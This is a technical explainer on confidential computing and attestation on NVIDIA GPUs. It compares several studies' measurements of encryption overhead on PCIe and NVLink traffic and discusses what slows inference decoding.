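# The measured performance cost of confidential computing and attestation on AI accelerators

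## How confidential computing and attestation work on an AI accelerator

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect data while a computer is processing it. Disk and network encryption protect data in storage and in transit, but a processor needs unencrypted data to compute, and whoever runs the machine can normally read the data then. A confidential-computing processor runs the job in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the host operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) cannot read or alter. In attestation, the hardware signs a report of its identity, firmware and settings, and a remote party compares the report with known-good values.

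Cloud customers use confidential computing and attestation to keep prompts, training data and model weights away from the company that owns the servers. AI policy researchers are interested in using them to check what AI chips are and how their owners have configured them, and such checks might have to run across very large fleets for years. A 2% slowdown would lead to quite different policies from a 35% slowdown, and results near both figures have been measured on the same generation of GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured about 1–3% lost throughput with well-configured inference software and 30–40% with stock software. Understanding this gap requires knowing which parts of the server the hardware encrypts and how often a workload crosses between them.

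### The parts of the server, and which of them the hardware encrypts

An AI server has one or two CPUs, which run the operating system and the serving software, and often eight GPUs, which do the arithmetic. The CPU's memory chips are on the motherboard. Each GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is inside the GPU's chip package and holds the model's weights during use. PCIe, a general-purpose connection, joins the CPU to the GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's much faster link, joins the GPUs to one another through switch chips called NVSwitches.

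A GPU needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to support confidential computing. These technologies run the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypt that machine's memory so the host cannot read it. The GPU's driver also runs inside the virtual machine. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* describes the H100 as the first AI accelerator with comprehensive confidential computing features, and dates the software support to July 2023.

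The design assumes a strong attacker. In the threat model that Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, set out for NVIDIA's system, the attacker may control the host operating system and the hypervisor, reflash the GPU's firmware, and watch or alter traffic on the PCIe link. Two things fall outside the model: denial of service, and sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. (The second exclusion weighs more when the suspected attacker owns the chip and can take it apart at leisure.)

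This threat model largely explains where data are encrypted. Verma and Drean (2026) write in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the hardware must encrypt and authenticate whatever leaves the protected chip, while data inside it stay unencrypted. HBM is inside the package, so the GPU computes on plaintext at full speed, and a firewall blocks the host from accessing it.

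Gu and colleagues tested part of that firewall on an H100. They read the whole 16 MB window through which the host normally accesses the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented what those fields do.

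Asad and Grunseid write that data also stay encrypted in GPU memory, but Edgeless Systems states, as do Verma and Drean, that the GPU does not encrypt its on-package memory (HBM). The second account fits the measurements better, since Asad and Grunseid themselves found almost no overhead for computation on the GPU, so HBM is more accurately described as isolated than as encrypted.

NVIDIA's last two widely measured GPU generations, Hopper (H100 and H200) and Blackwell (B200 and B300), differ mainly in how their confidential computing modes handle traffic between GPUs.

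| Part | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe traffic, CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU cores and HBM | In the clear, behind a firewall | In the clear, behind a firewall |
| NVLink traffic, GPU to GPU | In the clear (eight-GPU mode) | Encrypted |
| NVSwitch | Inside the trusted boundary | Outside it, sees only ciphertext |

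Hopper's multi-GPU mode is called Protected PCIe. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes it as an all-or-nothing arrangement in which one virtual machine receives all eight GPUs of a server and the NVLink traffic between them stays unencrypted. NVIDIA said it left out NVLink encryption for performance reasons, and it extended attestation to the switches, which handle plaintext. Someone able to tap an NVLink connection on a Hopper server could therefore read its traffic.

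Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink itself, but support for it took a while to reach users. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer found NVLink missing from an eight-GPU confidential virtual machine. A later post confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with version 590 of the driver.

The stronger boundary also prevents NVSwitches from helping GPUs combine their results. GPUs that share one model often perform an all-reduce, an operation that adds up their partial results and gives each GPU the total. An NVSwitch can normally do part of that addition as the numbers pass through, using a feature called multicast. On Blackwell in confidential mode, the switch receives only ciphertext, which it cannot add, so multicast is disabled and the GPUs do the addition themselves. The loss of multicast therefore slows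 multi-GPU work on Blackwell, in addition to the slowdown from encryption.

### One request on the confidential path

Before any work starts, the driver in the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU carry out a cryptographic handshake and agree on a master secret. From this they derive separate keys for separate channels. On the H100, Gu and colleagues counted six keys for the control processor, six for a security processor called SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, the GPU units that move data in and out. Each of the 32 keys covers one combination of logical copy engine (eight), direction (two), and software privilege level (two).

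A user's prompt then travels as follows.

1. The prompt arrives over an encrypted network connection, and the serving software decrypts it in the virtual machine's private memory.
2. The GPU may not read private memory. A CPU core therefore encrypts the data a second time, with a key the GPU shares, and writes the result into a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary shared memory that the host can see but not decipher.
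3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks an authentication tag to detect tampering, and decrypts the data into the protected part of HBM.
4. The CPU sends commands that tell the GPU what to compute. They need protection as well.
5. The GPU runs the model on plaintext.
6. A copy engine encrypts the result, a single token in the usual case, and places it in a bounce buffer. The CPU decrypts it into private memory, and the serving software sends it to the user over the network.

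The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. Each message also uses a counter that both ends advance in step, so a valid message that an attacker records and resends fails authentication. Model weights take the same route, normally only once, at start-up.

In ordinary operation, the GPU reads data directly from the CPU's memory, so steps 2 and 3 are a single transfer. The confidential path adds a copy and a round of encryption that runs in software on the CPU. Asad and Grunseid recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption function in OpenSSL, a standard cryptography library, while 8.25 GiB moved from GPU to CPU, or about 517 KB per call. They also found that the GPU's driver manages its own bounce buffers and bypasses SWIOTLB, the Linux kernel's general mechanism for them, which Verma and Drean had named as an example, so tuning SWIOTLB would not speed up this path.

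It is less certain how the commands in step 4 travel, because NVIDIA keeps the relevant software closed. Gu and colleagues describe their account as reasoned speculation. They think the driver probably encrypts small items, such as a function's arguments, and a security engine on the GPU fetches and checks them. They were able to inspect the channel to the control processor, and found its contents encrypted but most of the surrounding bookkeeping data readable, which is enough for a hostile host to follow which operations are under way.

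A newer method would remove the need for bounce buffers. Two industry protocols, TDISP and IDE, let a CPU admit a verified device into the trusted boundary and encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, after which the GPU can read private memory directly. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of this, but the CPU, operating system and driver must support it too. According to Gu and colleagues, driver 590 still used bounce buffers on both GPU generations, and Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. Verma and Drean, and Asad and Grunseid, used driver 595 and still describe bounce buffers. Their results therefore measure the overhead of the bounce-buffer design, and part of that overhead may disappear when the newer method arrives.

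### Kernel launches, prefill and decode

The prompt itself is tiny, a few kilobytes of text. What makes the CPU–GPU path matter is the number of crossings.

A GPU runs work only when the CPU commands it to. A kernel launch is a command to run one GPU function, called a kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel). Producing a single token takes hundreds or thousands of launches; the simplified 36-layer model that Asad and Grunseid built for their tests needed about 181. In confidential mode, each launch takes a fixed amount of extra time. CUDA graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's CUDA programming platform, avoid much of this delay by letting software record a sequence of launches once and then replay it with a single command. The alternative, launching each kernel separately, is called eager mode. CUDA graphs are an ordinary optimisation on a normal server, but the added launch time makes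 them nearly a necessity on a confidential one.

The two phases of language-model inference use this path differently. In prefill, the model reads the entire prompt in one parallel pass, which involves a lot of arithmetic but relatively few crossings. In decode, it produces the answer token by token. Each token depends on the one before it, so every step needs its own commands and its own readback of the result. Because decode steps are short, a fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each one.

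Time to first token (TTFT) runs from the arrival of a request to the first token of the answer, and is mostly spent on prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) measures decode speed as the average interval between later tokens; Verma and Drean use the near-synonym inter-token latency. Both measures depend on concurrency, the number of requests the server handles at once. A server handling 64 requests can advance all of them in one decode step, so the commands for that step produce 64 tokens instead of one.

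If a model is too large or too slow on one GPU, operators often use tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across several GPUs. The GPUs must then combine their partial results in each layer through an all-reduce over NVLink. This second kind of crossing adds its own overhead, which can grow with the workload, while the overhead of the first kind stays fixed.

### Attestation

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. At start-up, the GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements (cryptographic hashes) of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and signs that key's certificate with the built-in key. When a verifier requests evidence, the GPU returns a report with 64 measurement records of its firmware and configuration, signed with the attestation key. The verifier can be a program inside the confidential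 virtual machine or a remote service such as NVIDIA's. It follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with NVIDIA that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with the correct values NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver version. The CPU supplies a similar report about the virtual machine. Ordinarily, programs may use the GPU only after the check succeeds, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the check as typically a one-time event at start-up. A government that relied on this check would be relying on NVIDIA, because NVIDIA makes the key, certifies it and publishes the reference values.

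### Counting the cost

Take a job that needs time T_off normally and T_on in confidential mode. The slowdown factor is

s = T_on / T_off.

The machine now completes 1/s as much work per hour, so the throughput loss, the share of normal output that has gone missing, is

t = 1 − 1/s.

To restore the original throughput, an operator needs 1/(1 − t) times as many GPUs. The increase is t/(1 − t), which equals s − 1. If s = 1.25, throughput falls by 20% and the operator needs 25% more GPUs.

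| Slowdown factor s | Throughput loss t | Extra GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 1.10 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 20.0% | 25% |
| 1.50 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 2.00 | 50.0% | 100% |

The last two columns show why two people can publish different percentages for the same data. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a B200 produced 1,772 tokens per second with confidential mode off and 1,179 with it on. The difference of 593 is a 33% loss relative to the first figure or a 50% overhead relative to the second, and both are correct. The two percentages are nearly equal for small slowdowns (2.0% against 2.04%), but they give very different impressions when the slowdown is near a factor of two.

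Latency increases are measured relative to the unprotected time, so they equal s − 1, which is larger than the corresponding loss in throughput. Verma and Drean, for example, list a single-request test in which inter-token latency rose by 118% and decode throughput fell to 0.52 of normal. A 118% rise would imply throughput of 0.46, so the two figures don't convert exactly, presumably because one is based on the median gap between tokens and the other on the whole run. Where a study reports throughput directly, that figure is therefore better than one converted from latency.

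Results for single components need one more step. Suppose an operation takes up a fraction f of the normal running time and becomes k times slower. If nothing else changes, and nothing overlaps with it,

s = 1 + f(k − 1).

If launches normally fill a tenth of the running time and each takes 3.5 times as long, the whole job slows by a factor of 1.25. When each crossing adds a fixed delay instead, the formula is s = 1 + nc/T, where n is the number of crossings per step, c is the time each one adds, and T is the normal length of the step. In the B200 test above, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to a step of 4.51 milliseconds. If the step had taken 20 milliseconds because the server was handling more requests at once, the same addition would have given s = 1.11. The formula assumes that the added delays don't overlap with other work. A GPU with other work queued can hide a delay entirely,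 while a badly timed delay can leave it idle for longer than the formula predicts.

The measured overhead also depends on which protections are off in the baseline. Verma and Drean, and Asad and Grunseid, switch the GPU's confidential mode and the CPU's memory encryption together, so their figures cover the combined overhead of both. A comparison with a server that runs no virtual machine would also include the overhead of virtualisation. The formula for extra GPUs assumes enough requests to spread over them, so a lone user waiting for a slow answer gains little from a second server.

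### Accelerators from other companies

Rubin is NVIDIA's third generation of confidential computing platform. NVIDIA states that Rubin extends confidential computing from one server to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, with performance close to that of unencrypted operation, but it publishes no Rubin measurements with that statement.

Comparable features on other accelerators are harder to identify. AMD (2026) announced its MI400 GPUs with hardware protections that include secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but it named no confidential mode and gave no overhead figures. AMD's established confidential computing technology is SEV-SNP, which is for CPUs.

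Google uses its own accelerators, called TPUs, for Private AI Compute, the service behind some AI features of its Pixel phones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google runs them in hardened servers without the shell access that administrators normally have. Google says the protection began with the sixth TPU generation and calls its security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Only attested workloads can run on these machines. The stated scope of an outside security assessment by NCC Group (2025) includes the hardened TPU platform but not a comparison of speed with the protections on and off.

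Amazon's cloud division, AWS, relies on isolation. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that there is no mechanism for anyone to log in to the host machines or read a customer's memory, and that this also holds across AI accelerators. AWS has offered attestation of ordinary cloud instances since 2025. Wilson gives no overhead figures, and a design that keeps operators out without encrypting the path to the accelerator would probably have different overhead from NVIDIA's.

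Many of the measured NVIDIA systems use Intel's TDX for the CPU half of confidential computing. It is unclear whether Intel's own Gaudi accelerators or Huawei's Ascend chips have a production confidential-computing mode, and neither appears in the benchmarks by Verma and Drean, Asad and Grunseid, or NVIDIA. Academic prototypes exist for other kinds of accelerator, as Gu and colleagues note, but measurements from a prototype on modified hardware are a poor guide to the overhead in a commercial fleet. For now, estimates of that overhead on other companies' chips are extrapolated from NVIDIA's.

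## Component tests of traffic between CPU and GPU

A component test times a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, a copy or a kernel launch, with confidential mode off and then on. Three studies from mid-2026 supply the main results for Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai wrote one with Daniyal Khan. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports tests from Phala, and Verma and Drean ran theirs at Tinfoil. All three companies sell confidential computing, so they gain if its overhead looks small. They may also gain if the overhead looks large until an expert tunes the software, and all three studies describe overhead of that kind.

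*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) provides an independent check on the previous generation, with timings of dozens of ordinary GPU programs on an H100 at the University of Virginia.

| Study | GPUs | What differs between the paired runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | GPU confidential mode and Intel TDX, on one physical host |
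| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000, with one H200 as a check | Confidential mode, with the same test program |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200, eight of each | GPU confidential mode and Intel TDX |
| Yang and colleagues | H100 | Ordinary virtual machine against a TDX one |

Yin and Wang had the B300 server only for a limited time, so they ran long experiments on the PCIe path with an RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card without NVLink.

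### Computation, memory and power

Confidential mode barely slows computation on the GPU. On a B300, Yin and Wang multiplied 8,192 by 8,192 matrices at 1,573.7 trillion operations per second with confidential mode off and 1,569.8 trillion with it on, a ratio of 0.998. They then recorded 96,000 multiplications in one CUDA graph, which left no work for the CPU until the end of the run. That run took 7,029 milliseconds with the mode off and 7,038 with it on. On the H100, Yang and colleagues found that kernels ran 0.48% longer on average in confidential mode.

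Yin and Wang's test that reads and writes 1 GiB of GPU memory ran at 0.912 of its normal speed in confidential mode, falling from 3,156 to 2,879 GB/s, even though the GPU does not encrypt that memory. If each timed operation moves 1 GiB, the gap is about 33 microseconds per operation. Verma and Drean found that launching a kernel and waiting for it to finish takes about 41 microseconds longer in confidential mode on the same type of GPU. The slowdown may therefore come from a longer delay in starting the work, with no change in the speed of the memory itself.

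Programs that use unified virtual memory are an exception. This feature gives the CPU and GPU one shared address space and moves pages between them on demand, so in confidential mode the GPU has to fetch encrypted pages during a computation. Yang and colleagues found that such kernels took on average 189 times as long as ordinary ones in confidential mode, compared with 5.3 times as long without it. Language-model servers usually avoid this problem because they keep their weights on the GPU.

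Confidential mode takes little GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid found that it reserves 700 MB on a B200, about 0.4% of the 183 GB that programs can use. It can take more of the server's own memory. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* that, with older versions of the virtualisation program QEMU, a host needs twice as much memory as it can give to virtual machines. A newer version fixes this. Yang and colleagues found that allocating GPU memory took 5.7 times as long in confidential mode and freeing it took 10.5 times as long, but a model server does most of its allocation once, at start-up.

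Confidential mode can lower power draw while raising the energy used per token. On a well-configured server handling 64 requests at once, Asad and Grunseid recorded 728 watts with confidential mode off and 712 with it on, for almost the same output. On another server, where the GPU had to wait for the CPU between steps, power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but output fell by a larger proportion, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Energy per token therefore rose by 29%, from 0.062 to 0.080 joules. Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that confidential mode doesn't increase energy draw is right for power, but a badly configured server uses more energy for the same work, and its CPUs and cooling keep running while the GPU waits.

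### Copying data

The PCIe path between CPU and GPU is much slower in confidential mode. The table gives speeds for copying from CPU to GPU. Pinned memory is CPU memory that the operating system has locked in place so that the GPU can read it directly. Copying from it is normally faster than copying from pageable memory, which is ordinary CPU memory.

| Test | Off (GB/s) | On (GB/s) | Share kept |
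|---|---|---|---|
| B300, one context, Yin and Wang | 55.5 | 11.3 | 0.20 |
| H200, one context, Yin and Wang | 55.3 | 10.0 | 0.18 |
| B300, pinned, Verma and Drean | 55.7 | 4–11 | 0.07–0.20 |
| B300, pageable, Verma and Drean | 19.2 | 15.0 | 0.78 |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | 51.6 | 3.5 | 0.07 |

The RTX Pro 6000 reached 11.5–11.7 GB/s in Yin and Wang's single-context test, close to the speeds of the B300 and H200. Because such different GPUs have nearly the same limit, the bottleneck is probably in the protected copy path rather than the GPUs.

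Some of the spread between studies may come from encryption on the CPU. Yang and colleagues copied blocks ranging from 64 bytes to 1 GB on their H100 and never got above 3.03 GB/s. One core of their Intel processor could encrypt 3.36 GB/s with the same cipher, which would explain the limit if a single core did all the encryption. When Yin and Wang switched off their processor's special instructions for encryption, two-way transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. When they switched off only the newest and widest of those instructions, the speed fell by just 3.4%. Encryption therefore affects transfer speed, but a faster cipher would have gained little on their machine. The age of the software matters too, since NVIDIA recommends version 3.5.0 or later of the OpenSSL library, which encrypts faster on recent processors.

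Slow bulk copying mostly affects start-up. A terabyte of model weights would take about 89 seconds to load at 11.3 GB/s, compared with 18 seconds at 55.5 GB/s. During decode, only a few kilobytes move between CPU and GPU per step, so the fixed overhead of each copy matters far more than the transfer speed.

Yin and Wang measured the fixed setup time by copying 32 bytes from GPU to CPU. Each copy took 40 microseconds in confidential mode and 17 in normal mode. At 12 GB/s, moving 32 bytes takes less than 3 nanoseconds, so practically all of the 40 microseconds is setup. Moving the data would take as long as the setup for a copy of about half a megabyte. Software that sends many small items separately repeats the setup for each one.

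Programmers usually hide such delays by running several copies at once in different CUDA streams, which are queues of GPU commands that may run in parallel. This did not help in confidential mode in the tests. With 16 streams, Yin and Wang's 32-byte copies still took 39 microseconds each, while in normal mode the time fell from 17 to 13 microseconds. An H200 showed the same pattern, at 35 and 34 microseconds. For large copies on the RTX Pro 6000, their total transfer rate stayed at 4.9–5.0 GB/s regardless of the number of streams. Asad and Grunseid likewise found that extra CPU threads did not raise the transfer rate on a B200.

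Using more CUDA contexts increases total transfer speed. A context is the private working state that a program sets up on a GPU, including its memory mappings, and most programs have one. On the RTX Pro 6000, going from one context to 24 raised the total from about 5 to about 35 GB/s. Separate processes, each with its own context, reached 34 GB/s on the B300, or 0.62 of the normal speed. Yin and Wang infer that the copies within a context queue for a small fixed set of secure channels. This agrees with NVIDIA's guide, which attributes the limit on contexts to the number of secure copy channels that the GPU supports. However, creating eight contexts took 5.2 seconds, and removing them took another 3.9.

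Pinned memory also loses its advantage. Yang and colleagues found pinned and pageable copies about equally fast on the H100 in confidential mode. NVIDIA's profiling tool labelled the pinned copies as "Managed", its term for unified memory, which suggests that the driver had substituted that slower mechanism. On the B300, Verma and Drean found pinned memory slower than pageable. They don't know why, but guess that NVIDIA has not optimised that path.

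The change with the largest consequences may be that asynchronous copies can make the CPU wait. Normally, a call for an asynchronous copy returns at once, and the CPU prepares the next piece of work while the GPU does the copying. All three Blackwell studies found that in confidential mode the call can hold up the CPU thread until the copy is done. NVIDIA also describes many of these copies as effectively synchronous.

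### Launching kernels

Kernel launches slow down as well, and the amount depends on the GPU and on what the test counts as a launch.

| Operation | Off (µs) | On (µs) | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, one launch, Asad and Grunseid | 3.45 | 15.7 | 4.6 |
| B300, one launch in a series, Verma and Drean | 7.4 | 26 | 3.5 |
| B300, launch and wait for the result, Verma and Drean | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |

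On the H200, Verma and Drean measured slowdown factors of about 2.0 for kernel launches in a series and 2.6 for launches with a wait. Yang and colleagues found an average launch slowdown of 1.42 on the H100, with one program at 5.31. In Verma and Drean's tests, launch overhead on Blackwell doubled when they went from one GPU to the multi-GPU mode, an increase that Hopper did not show. They say the cause is unclear.

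A launch carries very little data, so encrypting it should take almost no time, and the work around the encryption is more likely to cause the slowdown. The protected route that Gu and colleagues describe for a function's arguments also applies to its launch settings. Yang and colleagues traced one launch under confidential computing through the software on the CPU and found about 52 nested function calls, compared with about 37 for an ordinary launch. The additional calls included allocating a bounce buffer and asking the hypervisor to turn private memory into shared memory. Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption library used only 0.5% of CPU time during decode with CUDA graphs and 2.1% without them.

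Whether a slower launch delays the whole program depends on what the GPU is doing in the meantime. Yang and colleagues express this in a formula for total running time, which in simplified notation is

P = (1 − α)M + Σ Lᵢ + Σ (1 − βᵢ)Kᵢ + O.

M is the time spent copying, Lᵢ the time to launch kernel i (including any wait beforehand), Kᵢ the time that kernel spends queuing and running, and O the time spent on everything else, such as allocating memory. α is the share of copying time that overlaps with other work, and βᵢ is the corresponding share of Kᵢ. When kernels run for a long time, the CPU can launch the next ones while the GPU is busy, so slower launches raise βᵢ and the total time barely changes. When kernels are very short, as in one benchmark program with 1,611 launches, βᵢ is already close to 1 and the GPU is waiting for commands, so each microsecond added to a launch lengthens the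 run.

Language-model decoding runs short kernels when the model is small and requests are few, and long kernels when the model is large and requests are many.

### The dispute over what slows decoding

The companies agree that the GPU's arithmetic does not cause slow decoding, but disagree about the cause. In one of their central experiments, Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown mainly to launches. Yin and Wang rule out launches and attribute the slowdown to small copies.

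Asad and Grunseid's example is the B200 test in which output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. With eight requests at a time, each decode step produced eight tokens, so a step took 8 / 1,772 seconds (4.51 milliseconds) in normal mode and 8 / 1,179 seconds (6.79 milliseconds) in confidential mode. Each launch takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode (15.7 − 3.45), so about 185 launches per step would account for the whole 2.28-millisecond difference.

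They argue that vLLM does issue about that many, even with CUDA graphs, because it records each step in pieces, with a break at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones). In a synthetic test, a step recorded in one piece took only 1.04 times as long in confidential mode.

The figure of 185 launches should be checked by counting them directly, because Asad and Grunseid inferred it from the delay. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* documentation says the default is now to record a pure decode step as one full graph, and to use pieces only for steps that include prefill. If the B200 server used that default, it would have needed far fewer than 185 launches. vLLM does fall back to pieces when the attention software can't support a full graph, so Asad and Grunseid may still be right about their own run. With graphs switched off, the same server fell from 246 to 127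 tokens per second, an extra 30.5 milliseconds per step. At 12 microseconds each, that would take roughly 2,500 launches, which could also be checked by counting.

Yin and Wang studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a B300 with 128 requests at a time. The average time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. To see which operations had become slower, they used the profiler in PyTorch, the programming library on which vLLM runs. The profile contained 1,138 calls that each allocated new pinned memory and copied a small item from there to the GPU. The average length of these calls rose from 31.7 to 1,389 microseconds. Together they took 1.54 seconds longer, and the whole profiled run took 1.56 seconds longer. Copies into memory that vLLM had already set aside were only 1.2 times slower.

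Most of the recorded 1,389 microseconds was probably the CPU waiting inside the call for something else to finish, because the copy itself should take far less time. Yin and Wang put the setup time for a copy at about 330 microseconds in one part of the paper and measured 40 microseconds for the 32-byte copies in another. vLLM makes six of the suspect calls per step, so even at 330 microseconds each they would account for only about 2 of the 8.7 milliseconds added to the step.

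Yin and Wang's own patches also suggest that the copies and allocations were not themselves the main cost. Combining some of the small copies saved 1.0 millisecond per step, and reusing the same pinned memory added 0.7 milliseconds. Only a change to the order in which vLLM schedules its work made a large difference. With that change, the gap between confidential and normal mode was 0.36 milliseconds per step.

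Their argument that launches don't cause the slowdown also has a gap. The chain of 96,000 multiplications they cite ran as a single graph, so it contained almost no launches. They also report that turning off CUDA graphs slowed the server equally in both modes. But in Verma and Drean's tests, turning graphs off raised vLLM's decode overhead by 25–35 percentage points, and in Asad and Grunseid's, it raised the slowdown factor from 1.50 to 1.94.

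Verma and Drean offer an explanation that fits more of the evidence. At the end of each step, the CPU has to read back the new token. The copy is tiny, but in confidential mode it can block the thread that schedules the work, so the thread can't prepare the next step while the GPU finishes the current one. They attribute the slowdown to this lost overlap. Asad and Grunseid adopt the same explanation for SGLang, another serving program, where the loss was 34–39% even though the decode steps ran as full graphs. Later in their paper they also apply it to vLLM's 50% slowdown, so the paper gives two explanations for the same 2.28 milliseconds.

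NVIDIA names both causes, and writes that launch latency is often the larger factor for inference. It publishes no breakdown to support the ranking.

An experiment could separate the effects of launches and blocking copies by running one model on one server in both modes and changing two settings independently: whether vLLM records decode steps whole, in pieces or not at all, and whether the blocking copies happen on the scheduling thread or a separate one. A counter on the CPU would count the launches in each step. If launches are the cause, the extra time should fall in proportion to their number, from 2.28 milliseconds at 185 launches to a few hundredths of a millisecond at one or two. If blocking copies are the cause, the extra time should remain when steps are recorded whole and disappear when the copies move to another thread. Repeating the experiment with 8 and 128 requests would show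 whether the cause changes with the length of the step.

The main cause of the delay may well change with step length, because a 4.5-millisecond step has little GPU work to overlap with 185 slow launches, while a 27-millisecond step has plenty. For now, the blocking copy is the better-supported cause on SGLang and in Yin and Wang's large runs. Slow launches clearly matter when graphs are off, and the cause in the B200 example is unresolved. In either case, most of the delay comes from how the serving software uses the CPU–GPU path, which its developers can change without waiting for new chips.

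### Measurement traps

Confidential mode disables some of the tools engineers normally use to measure traffic between the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's guide marks the usual GPU timers, called CUDA events, as "Inaccurate. Not recommended", and says that firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems, its main profiler. Asad and Grunseid say the timers are restricted deliberately, because precise timings can leak information about protected data. Yang and colleagues got around the restriction by putting the H100 in a developer mode that exposes its performance counters, so their event timings come from a slightly different setting from the one customers use. Yin and Wang inferred their figure of 330 microseconds from the CPU side and could not observe the copy channels directly.

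The missing timers can also slow the server. Serving programs often include an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. If the timers are unreliable, it may keep a slow one, and the slowdown will then appear in a benchmark as encryption overhead. NVIDIA replaced the event timers with a clock on the GPU that still works in confidential mode, as did Asad and Grunseid.

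Leftover state on a GPU can distort a comparison even more. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, it raised the measured overhead from about 2% to 16%. Anyone comparing the two modes should start both runs from a freshly reset GPU, particularly because switching modes may reset it for only one run.

Figures within a single paper don't always agree. Asad and Grunseid give 3.5 GB/s for copies to the GPU in their results and about 10 GB/s in their advice to operators. Yin and Wang report both 5 and 11.5 GB/s for the RTX Pro 6000 in a single context, from different test programs. The measured loss also depends on the time window. For Qwen3.6-27B on the B300, Yin and Wang report a 13% loss over a whole benchmark and 26% in the steady period after warm-up.

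Finally, many of the results come from single runs. Verma and Drean generally ran each inference setting once in each mode. Yin and Wang's B300 figures also come from single runs. They could not repeat these after returning the hardware, and they ask readers to rely only on the large effects. Asad and Grunseid estimate the noise in their single runs at about two percentage points either way. In one of those runs, the server was 2.4% faster with confidential mode on.

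## Component tests of encrypted links between GPUs

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and multiplies the incoming numbers by that slice, which gives only part of each sum the layer needs. An all-reduce adds these partial sums across the GPUs. A typical layer has an attention block and a block that processes each token separately, and Verma and Drean note that an all-reduce follows each. A 60-layer model therefore needs about 120 all-reduces per decode step, and each must normally finish before the next calculation can start.

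The messages vary widely in size. Suppose a model represents each token by 8,192 numbers of two bytes each. An all-reduce then handles 16 KiB when the server decodes for one request, 1 MiB when it decodes for 64, and 128 MiB when it reads an 8,192-token prompt in prefill. Decode depends mostly on how quickly an exchange can start, and prefill on how fast the link moves data.

Other ways of splitting a model produce different traffic. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers, so data move between GPUs only from one group to the next. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks. The GPUs use an exchange called an all-to-all to send each token to the GPUs that hold its sub-networks.

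### Sharing a server's links

Hopper protects its unencrypted NVLink traffic by giving one customer the whole server. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that this mode works only on air-cooled systems with four NVSwitches.

Blackwell's encryption lets customers share the switches. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 predefined partitions: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two, and eight of one. Turning a partition on or off took 10–20 seconds. They ran two confidential virtual machines at the same time, each with two GPUs, and neither machine could detect the other's GPUs.

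Inside one of these two-GPU machines, data copied between the GPUs moved at 510.4 GB/s. This is about 45 times the speed measured from CPU to GPU in confidential mode, so encrypted NVLink is still very fast. But the tests included no matching run with confidential mode off, so the figure doesn't show how much encryption slows the transfer. The tests also included no all-reduce timings, and a software bug on the host prevented a test of all eight GPUs together.

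With NVLink disabled, NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, fell back to ordinary network software and transferred data at about 10 MB/s. A misconfigured server could therefore make confidential mode look tens of thousands of times slower than it is.

Attestation covers less of this arrangement than of a single GPU. A host program called Fabric Manager sets up the partitions and the routes through the switches. The customer can verify the GPUs and inspect the layout of the links from inside the virtual machine, but Yin and Wang found no way to verify Fabric Manager or the routes it had set. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but a verifier would still have to trust the host about which GPUs a switch connects.

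### Bandwidth and latency on the B200

According to a reply in NVIDIA's forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, dedicated hardware encrypts the link at "(near) line speeds". Asad and Grunseid tested this claim on four B200s. The losses below are calculated from the raw speeds they reported.

| Test | Off (GB/s) | On (GB/s) | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
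| Read, copy engine | 9,170 | 8,070 | 12.0% |
| Write, copy engine | 9,292 | 8,278 | 10.9% |
| Two-way write, copy engine | 18,471 | 16,411 | 11.2% |
| Read, by a kernel | 9,388 | 7,693 | 18.1% |
| Write, by a kernel | 8,591 | 7,017 | 18.3% |
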